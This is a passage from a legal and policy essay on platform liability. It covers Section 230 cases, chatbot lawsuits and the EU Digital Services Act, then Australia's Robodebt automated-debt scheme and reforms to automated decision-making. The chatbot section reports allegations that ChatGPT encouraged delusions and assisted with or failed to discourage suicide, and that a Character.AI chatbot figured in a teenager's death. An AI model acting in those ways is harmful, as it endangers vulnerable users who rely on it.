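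Plaintiffs found a more successful approach in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents alleged that many users expected a reward in the app for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this.

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a claim only if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the material. The court let the parents' suit against Snap go ahead because it did not meet the second or third condition. The parents accused Snap of breaching a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met without changing or removing anything users posted. Snap had also made the filter itself.

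### Recommendations in the Supreme Court and after

Nohemi Gonzalez, a Californian student, was among the people Islamic State killed in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube's algorithms had recommended the group's videos and so helped it recruit. Lower courts held that Section 230 barred the claim. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2023.

The two sides disagreed about what "publisher" means, as the parties in *Zeran* had. Google relied on the everyday meaning, arguing that publishers promote and recommend things, so a suit over recommendations treats the company as a publisher. The family and the federal government relied on defamation law, where a publisher is liable for passing on a harmful statement. On that reading, a personalized recommendation is a further act for which the company can be liable.

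Rozenshtein thinks neither side had a decisive argument about the text of Section 230. Three justices said they were confused. Justice Elena Kagan called the law "a pre-algorithm statute" and joked that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet".

The court avoided the question. In May 2023 it decided a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, brought by the family of a man whom Islamic State had killed in Istanbul. It held unanimously that the platforms had not knowingly helped the attackers. It reasoned that the platforms' algorithms sorted all material alike, and that the companies had merely failed to stop terrorists from using services open to everyone. Since the Gonzalez family's claim had the same flaw, the court did not need to interpret Section 230.

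Section 230's two sponsors, Wyden and Cox (2023), welcomed the decisions and wrote that the rulings had provided legal certainty. That is generous, because they also acknowledged that Section 230 was not the reason the companies won. The court had settled what counts as aiding terrorism under one statute and left the scope of Section 230's immunity unchanged.

In July 2024 a Supreme Court ruling on a different subject unsettled it by suggesting that the First Amendment's protection of free speech may cover how platforms select and arrange posts according to their own standards. In August the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after trying a dangerous "challenge" shown in a video on her personalised For You page. The judges reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, it can't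 also be information provided by someone else. They added that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching for it.

The last step in that reasoning is doubtful. A newspaper expresses a view when it chooses to print a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote the letter. Prodigy also made editorial choices, and Congress passed Section 230 largely to protect services like it from the resulting liability. The distinction between searching and recommending is easier to defend, because a child who has not searched for a video sees it only if the company's system shows it to her.

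Other judges disagree with the Philadelphia court. In February 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, ruled that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Immunity for recommendations therefore varies across the country, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the difference.

It is also unclear which rule would reduce harm. Platforms use much the same software to demote bad posts as to promote popular ones, and a company afraid of liability might stop ranking altogether. Rozenshtein expects the largest platforms to keep ranking, because users and advertisers would abandon an unsorted feed, while some smaller ones would close. He thinks nobody can say whether the surviving platforms would carry more or less harmful material.

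### How a design claim avoids the immunity

Thousands of families, school districts and states have built on *Lemmon* in suits alleging that companies designed their platforms to addict children. A plaintiff who complains about a post will probably lose under Section 230, but one who complains about autoplay can argue that the company built that feature and that the claim does not depend on what any video shows.

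Judges have not agreed on which features Section 230 protects. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees the national group of suits, let plaintiffs pursue claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a person's appearance. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote compulsive use, because the companies could fix those only by changing how they published users' material.

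The highest court in Massachusetts interpreted the limits of Section 230 differently on 10 April 2026, ruling that Meta must face the state attorney general's lawsuit over Instagram. Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case* lists the features at issue, including constant notifications, infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts and "intermittent variable rewards", which arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. According to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026), no state's highest court had previously considered whether Section 230 bars such claims.

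The judges unanimously let the case proceed. They held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable both for spreading information and for its content. The state's claim was "indifferent as to the content published". Meta objected that its features could not addict anyone without users' posts. The court answered that needing content to work is different from causing harm through that content. A separate claim that Meta had lied about Instagram's safety was easier to allow because it concerned the company's own statements.

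Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, thinks this reasoning could end the immunity altogether. He compares Instagram's features to a newspaper's decision to put a story on the front page under a large headline. He considers choosing a story and choosing how to present it to be one editorial decision, so a plaintiff can turn almost any complaint about content into one about presentation. He also notes that the court went beyond *Lemmon* by denying protection to Instagram's features even though it accepted that they, unlike the speed filter, were tools for publishing.

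The privacy group EPIC had urged the court to rule this way. EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) calls the decision a step towards holding companies accountable when they knowingly or recklessly hurt users for profit.

Goldman's analogy is strong where the harm depends on what the posts show, but weaker where it does not. A teenager who stays up until three in the morning because each cooking video starts another would have lost the same sleep if the videos had been about football. If the teenager develops an eating disorder after the feed fills with praise of extreme thinness, the content matters a great deal. Many plaintiffs allege general damage to their mental health, which can combine both kinds of harm, and a jury may not have to separate them.

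Companies can also object under the First Amendment, which protects publishers even where Section 230 does not. If arranging posts is a form of expression, a court that orders a company to arrange them differently, or to pay damages for how it arranged them, may be penalising lawful speech. Goldman suggests that the Massachusetts court may have strengthened this defence for Meta by describing Instagram's features as publishing tools. The defence seems stronger for ranking, which reflects some judgment about what is worth seeing, than for a notification sent during a school lesson. The Massachusetts judges did not decide the First Amendment question because they reviewed only the Section 230 one.

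### Verdicts and settlements

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, identified as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, while lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into material that Section 230 protects. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies were negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

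A verdict in New Mexico had come the day before, and a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) prematurely declared that the companies' freedom to addict children was over. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July. The appeal will give higher judges a chance to decide whether the case was really about design.

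The $6 million was tiny for companies of this size, but there are many more plaintiffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, counts about 2,400 suits affected by the Ninth Circuit's 10 August ruling on immediate appeals. That ruling left open what Section 230 covers. If each suit cost $6 million, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many of the suits would probably fail, so this is not a forecast, but the potential total helps explain why a company might settle.

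Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states. Their federal trial had begun in Oakland the week before, and the jury was expecting to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The settlement equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and little more than 1 per cent of the $1.4 trillion demand that Stanciuc had reported before the trial.

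The other terms resemble ex ante rules. Meta will cap the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts. It will also control harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, which is a matter of content as well as design. A voluntary agreement can cover both without anyone deciding where Section 230's protection ends. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in her court after questioning lawyers about its details.

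A second Los Angeles trial ended the same way. Two plaintiffs had sued Meta and Snap over endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection. Snap settled on 2 November, before its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify (Bell, 2026, *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*). Settlements compensate plaintiffs quickly and can change a product, but they set no binding precedent.

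### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept hosts' existing conditional protection from liability and added duties that apply regardless of who wrote the posts. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, must assess each year how its service could harm society.

The examination must cover the spread of illegal material and effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, including the recommendation system's role in them. The company must repeat it before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must also take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit each year, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine the company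 up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

This avoids the American argument over whether a recommendation is the platform's information or its users'. Victims don't have to prove that a particular feature caused an injury, and a regulator can act before anyone sues. But the main duties are standards rather than specific rules, and each company makes the first assessment of itself. Knight Capital also reviewed its own controls and found them satisfactory. Audits and outside researchers should catch some of what a company misses, though the company pays the auditor, and researchers can work only with the data they get.

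The Commission's quickest success came from enforcing the duty to assess a feature's risks before launch. In spring 2024 TikTok released an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok had not submitted the required risk assessment. The Commission opened a case in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme throughout the EU.

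Penalties have come more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and two years later imposed its first fine under the act. X was fined €120 million for selling a "verified" badge that misled users, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. American officials attacked the fine as censorship, although none of the three breaches concerned the removal of posts. X had broken fairly specific duties, which are easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risks to society.

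A case against TikTok is a better test of that general duty. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the act, because TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. American juries and judges were considering largely the same features in those months. The provisional finding came two years after the investigation began, and TikTok had the right to reply before any final decision.

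### When the service writes the words

Wyden and Cox argue that Section 230 does not protect chatbots because it denies protection to anyone who creates or develops material, even in part. They wrote in 2023 that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested something similar during the *Gonzalez* hearing. Neither opinion binds a court, but both closely follow the wording of the law.

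A company's defense that its chatbot merely rearranges what others have written is persuasive only when the chatbot stays close to an identifiable source. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the plumber whom a forum user falsely accused of theft. If the chatbot quotes the accusation accurately and links to it, it is behaving much like a search engine, and the forum user provided the information. If it invents a criminal conviction, nobody else provided that information. Most summaries fall somewhere in between, and a court applying the Roommates.com test would ask whether the chatbot added the part that makes the summary defamatory.

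A company can win a lawsuit over its chatbot's output under ordinary law, without Section 230 immunity. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, the company had warned users about such errors, and Walters could show neither fault nor damage.

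*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned harm to the user. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and the public's right to receive them, and they did not rely on Section 230.

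In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

Under her decision and *Anderson*, a company that calls a chatbot's output its own speech may have a First Amendment defence but practically concedes that Section 230 does not apply. If it denies that the output is its speech, it makes the app look more like an ordinary product, for which manufacturers have long been liable.

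State governments have since brought larger cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Section 230 is unlikely to help OpenAI much against the deception claims, because they concern the company's own statements, as the deception claim against Meta did. The states will still have to prove that the statements were misleading.

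Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle these questions. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to end the immunity for claims involving generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a full debate that December, but Ted Cruz objected. If Wyden and Cox are right, the bill would change the law little but save years of argument. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin would let people sue AI developers for defective products under federal law. Another, from John Curtis and Mark Kelly, would require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause physical injury.

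Rozenshtein argued in 2023 that judges could make such legislation more likely by reading Section 230 narrowly. Congress tends to act when powerful interests press it to, and large platforms had little reason to want a new law while *Zeran* gave them nearly complete protection. The Massachusetts ruling and the cost of the settlements have given the platforms a reason to want clearer rules, though they may prefer that Congress restore the old ones.

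## Robodebt in Australia

Australia's federal government ran the Robodebt scheme itself, whereas private businesses ran the trading algorithms and internet platforms that states had to regulate. From July 2015 to November 2019, it used automated decision-making (software making, or largely determining, a decision about a person) to claim that hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients owed it money. The software was simple and worked as designed, but its central calculation gave wrong answers for many people with irregular earnings, and the government had no legal power to collect debts based on that calculation alone.

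Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, designed and ran it. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy and law.

### How averaging produced a debt

The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported to Centrelink every fortnight. Employers usually reported one total for the year to the tax office. If the two records did not match, the person might have under-reported their earnings. Before the scheme began, DHS staff investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records.

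Under Robodebt, software did most of this work. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes the steps. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it equally among the fortnights of the year. It then looked for fortnights when this average exceeded the earnings the person had reported. DHS invited the person to explain the difference. If the person did not disprove the supposed extra income, DHS demanded repayment of whatever benefit that income would have ruled out.

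This example simplifies the payment rules (all dollars in this section are Australian). Somebody earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. The job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person earns nothing, reports no earnings and correctly receives the full benefit. The tax office's total is $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit rules ignore the first $150 of fortnightly earnings and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that. An income of $500 is $350 over the limit, so the person appears to have been overpaid $175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that adds up to a debt of $2,275, although the person owes nothing.

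If another person earned $500 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for 13 of those fortnights and hid the earnings, that person really would owe $2,275. The tax office would hold the same total of $13,000 for both people, so DHS could not distinguish the honest person from the dishonest one using that total alone. Payslips would show the difference, but DHS no longer sought them out.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits do casual or occasional work, or work for part of the year and claim for the rest. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister.

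The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists, but DHS treated a person's failure to answer as enough to establish one. It pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who heard from DHS late in 2016 might need payslips more than five years old, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. People who had moved house might never see the letter. DHS could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

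The expected savings depended on this arrangement. An early briefing projected 866,857 of these reviews, saving about $1 billion, and linked that volume to averaging and an online process. Staff could not have investigated nearly that many cases by hand without a large increase in cost. DHS cut the manual investigation, which was the step most likely to have caught the errors.

### What Cabinet read

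In late 2014, before the scheme existed, DHS asked DSS about the idea. DSS's lawyers advised that the law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. Its policy staff gave similar advice and added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. This account comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt, which the federal judge Beach quotes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

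In February 2015 DHS sent ministers a briefing that included DSS's view that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. It also said, falsely, that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. The plan was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, so ministers had little chance of spotting a flaw that the document concealed.

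DSS seems to have dropped its objection because it thought DHS had given up averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for checking payments, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal. The Royal Commission also blamed Morrison, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why DSS's advice had changed. He knew that the plan still involved averaging and that DSS had said it needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared him of corrupt conduct, which is consistent with the Royal Commission's finding because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

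The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every such proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on the point. The second requirement is probably more useful. The 2015 proposal included such a statement, but it wrongly said that no new legislation was needed. If the 2014 advice had been attached, other departments could have seen the contradiction.

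### Why it took four years to stop

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and some critics suspected that averaging was unlawful. DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix what it regarded as teething problems. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. The government continued to raise debts based on averaging for almost three more years.

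The government's response to public criticism helped make that criticism less effective. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in February 2016, used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage complaints. It called this an abuse of his power, particularly since many of the people affected relied on his department for their income.

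The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS sent a document that combined the 2014 warning with a new, more favourable opinion. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. DSS also falsely said that DHS had changed its plan after 2014, so the old warning no longer applied. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and DHS restarted it.

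That inquiry did more harm than no inquiry would have, because ministers and officials could then cite an independent body that had found the scheme lawful. The anti-corruption investigation later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission recommended giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to demand information. Both changes should help, but the Social Security Act was public, and an outside lawyer could have read it without relying on DSS to be honest.

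DHS also hired the consultants PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. According to the Royal Commission, DHS paid for the contract in full but never received the final report, which was nearly finished. When investigators asked PwC in 2025 for any record of an instruction to stop work, the documents it provided contained none.

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and Beach notes that the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions, but each decision settled only the debt in dispute. The tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, and DHS did not appeal against them to a court, so the legal question never reached a judge whose ruling would have applied to everyone. DHS could accept each loss and keep collecting from everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that involve important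 points of law and making sure that senior officials see them.

A court case was a bigger threat, but individual debts were usually too small to justify the cost of one. Victoria Legal Aid eventually brought two. In the first, DHS recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. The second concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt based on averaging. While her case was under way, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid, in orders the government had agreed to.

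Both sides therefore agreed on the main point before a judge had to rule on it. The legal question was not especially hard. DSS's own lawyers had identified it five years earlier, and the Solicitor-General reached much the same conclusion. This time, however, the government faced a persistent claimant and a court whose ruling it could not ignore.

### How many people and how much money

Murphy and Beach give the same totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, or nearly $2,000 each.

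The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from July 2023, gives a different figure of more than 500,000 victims. It does not explain this figure, which may include people who received a letter and then supplied their own pay records. The court would not have counted them, because their debts, if they had any, did not rest on averaging. The statement also says the scheme ended in 2020. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, but did not agree to refund everybody until 2020.

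Reported figures for the cost of the first settlement also differ by a factor of ten. The New Daily (2023) reports a settlement of $1.2 billion, while the court approved about $112 million. The larger figure adds refunds and cancelled debts, which the government had mostly promised already, to the $112 million of new money. Using the court's later totals, the sum would be close to $1.9 billion, because the government gave up the whole $1.763 billion in debts. The $112 million is the right figure for what the government paid as compensation.

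### The settlement of 2021

The law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, but it settled without admitting liability for damages. Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. The $112 million in compensation, for being without the money and for any distress, comes to less than $300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs.

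Murphy also formally declared that a debt was invalid when the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person's pay was steady. The government could still use an average as part of its evidence if it also had payslips or a contract showing regular wages.

Murphy described the scheme as "a shameful chapter" and a massive failure of public administration. But to win much larger damages, the claimants would have needed to prove that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. Murphy saw little evidence of this and thought a "stuff-up" was usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy. That was a sensible reading of the documents the claimants had, but it later emerged that they did not have the important ones.

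### The Royal Commission and the new settlement

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission had powers that the class action's lawyers lacked in practice, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of the commission's findings. Holmes concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers repeated the phrase in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*.

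Many of the documents had not come out in the class action. Two of its members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that the court would not have approved the settlement if it had known what officials knew. The parties reached a deal through mediation in July 2025, before the appeal was heard, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

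Under the new settlement the government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. The new amount includes $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment scheme and $13.5 million for legal costs. It is almost five times the first settlement, although the debts and the people harmed were largely the same. Most of the increase must reflect the new evidence about what officials knew, which the government had in its files all along.

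The new claim was for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that an official commits by deliberately or recklessly abusing power. The claimants would have had to prove that an official acted beyond their powers, knew this or did not care, and knew of or was indifferent to the likely harm, and that the harm followed. Beach warned that this is hard to prove, but he thought the case was stronger for the period after early 2017, when the problems were well known. He added that if the officials had committed the wrong, it would have been "smooth sailing" to make the government pay for it.

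These remarks carry weight, but they are not a verdict, because no court tried the claim or heard the officials defend themselves. Beach drew mainly on the Royal Commission's report, which he acknowledged was hearsay. A judge approving a settlement has to decide only whether it is a fair compromise.

People who paid towards an unlawful debt can usually choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without providing evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which could award up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric injury and up to $20,000 for some other kinds of harm. There is no upper limit on aggravated damages, which compensate for especially insulting or high-handed treatment.

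Unlike the first settlement, this one also covers people who were close to someone who died. They can claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and the death caused them a psychiatric illness. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. Two mothers who had lost sons spoke at the hearing.

People who received a letter, sent in their real pay records and then got a debt based on those records will receive nothing. Some of them objected that they had suffered the same anguish. Beach thought the exclusion was fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. The exclusion follows from the legal claim, which was about averaging, but it means people get no compensation for the stress of having to disprove an accusation unless it led to a debt calculated by averaging.

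About 116,000 people registered, roughly 34 per cent of those eligible. The first settlement had not required registration, and one objector pointed out that many group members were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they now had to register. Beach accepted that many probably struggle with bureaucracy, and he allowed late registrations, but he thought the more complicated payments justified the requirement. People who did not respond to the notices still get nothing from the settlement, much as the original scheme penalised people for not answering letters. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

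The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

A litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, paid for much of the attempt to reopen the case, and Beach accepted that probably nobody else would have. The funder asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or $71.25 million. Independent lawyers appointed by the court to test the settlement suggested about $22.7 million. Beach allowed $35 million, around five times what the funder had spent on legal fees and insurance. The victims' chance of fair compensation therefore depended on a public inquiry releasing the documents and on a company expecting to profit from the case.

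Beach ended by describing a problem of moral hazard, which arises when people take risks whose consequences fall on others. Ministers and departments were free to gamble with Robodebt and were "insulated and detached" from the results. Shavell made a similar point about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but the mechanism here was different. The Australian government could easily afford the compensation, but the people who chose the scheme did not pay it, and most had moved on before the government had to pay. Beach thought automation magnifies the problem, and expected generative AI to bring greater benefits than older systems and risks at least as great. He held the people who design, introduce and control such systems responsible, and regarded the technology itself as morally neutral.

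### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, in a sealed chapter of its report. That body decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six should be investigated.

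The investigators held 35 days of private hearings and published their findings in March 2026. They found that the deceptions by Withnell and Wilson amounted to serious corrupt conduct. They cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS when the scheme began.

Nobody will be prosecuted as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explained that a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than its own, and could not use key admissions that the two had made during the investigation. When an inquiry can compel people to answer, witnesses are more likely to reveal what happened, but prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them. The public did get a fairly full account of Robodebt, where so much depended on what officials knew.

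### How far reform has gone

The Royal Commission made 56 numbered recommendations, and in November 2023 the government accepted all of them, at least in principle. It did not accept a further, unnumbered call by Holmes to repeal the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. The misleading 2015 proposal was a Cabinet document, so outsiders could not have checked it at the time.

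Two of the recommendations deal directly with automation. Under recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. People affected by a decision should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules the software follows. Under recommendation 17.2, the government should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults and for fairness.

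Letting experts read the software's rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt. Anybody who knew the welfare system and read that the software divided annual income by 26 would have quickly seen the flaw. A right to review would have added less, because recipients already had one. An auditor could also have helped if it had tested the software on real cases instead of relying, as the Ombudsman had, on what the departments told it.

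Progress on these two has been slow. Information Age reports that the government accepted 17.1 but noted an overlap with its planned changes to privacy law. Parliament passed some of those changes in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, they are due to require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in substantially automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the wider framework from November 2024 to January 2025.

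The government took the next public step in July 2026, when it made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework, one of five priorities for AI safety. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* also reports that in January the federal information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four stated that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming whether they used it, and none published a policy on its use.

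Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026), an entry on a site that tracks legislation. With some exceptions, it would also stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports Chaney's complaint that the government had promised to act on both recommendations and had delivered neither. Wright also writes that the government had still made no commitment. That overlooks the July announcement, although a plan to develop a framework does not yet protect anybody. Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support.

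The government can make a reasonable case for taking its time. A general law must fit with the privacy changes and the many statutes under which agencies already automate decisions, and conflicting definitions would confuse officials and the public. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" the two reforms. The government also dealt first with some of the failures that mattered most in 2015 and 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperating with the Ombudsman, and these should be enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct. Delay also preserves some benefits of automation, which even Chaney accepts can make routine decisions faster and more consistent.

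That case would be more convincing if the government had also waited to expand automation. Since November 2025 it has required that a computerised tool decide how much home support an older person receives. Human assessors collect the information but cannot override the result. Some people whose health had declined asked for a new assessment and were moved to a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman is investigating complaints, and the Senate has passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' judgment instead of replacing it. The lower house had not yet passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

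The government has also sought wider powers to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Its 2026 bill, as introduced, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion, a judgment or forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill offered too few safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. The government agreed to amendments that it said would strengthen safeguards for participants, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). It made further changes in August, and the law received royal assent on the 20th of that month, as Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?*

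Automating discretion is a bigger step than anything in Robodebt. A benefit recipient's earnings in a given fortnight are a fact, and a payslip could show that DHS had them wrong. No equivalent document shows that a disabled person needs twelve hours of help a week rather than eight. A person who disagrees with the software's answer has to challenge a judgment, which is hard without knowing how the software reached it. Published rules and a human who can change the result are therefore needed more here than they were in 2015, but the NDIS law came before the general framework.

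Automated penalties for jobseekers raise similar concerns. The employment department began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago, after errors in its computer system and failures to apply social security policy. In October 2026 it confirmed that they would resume, and said it was making the necessary changes to the system and improving guidance and training. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that welfare advocates wanted proof that the department had fixed the unlawful decision-making before the penalties resumed.

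## Automated fraud detection in Michigan and the Netherlands

Under Robodebt, Australia told people that they owed money. Michigan officials used a similar calculation to accuse people of fraud as well, and the penalty could be four times the supposed debt. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, almost two years before Australia began averaging incomes, and stopped using it for automatic findings of fraud in August 2015.

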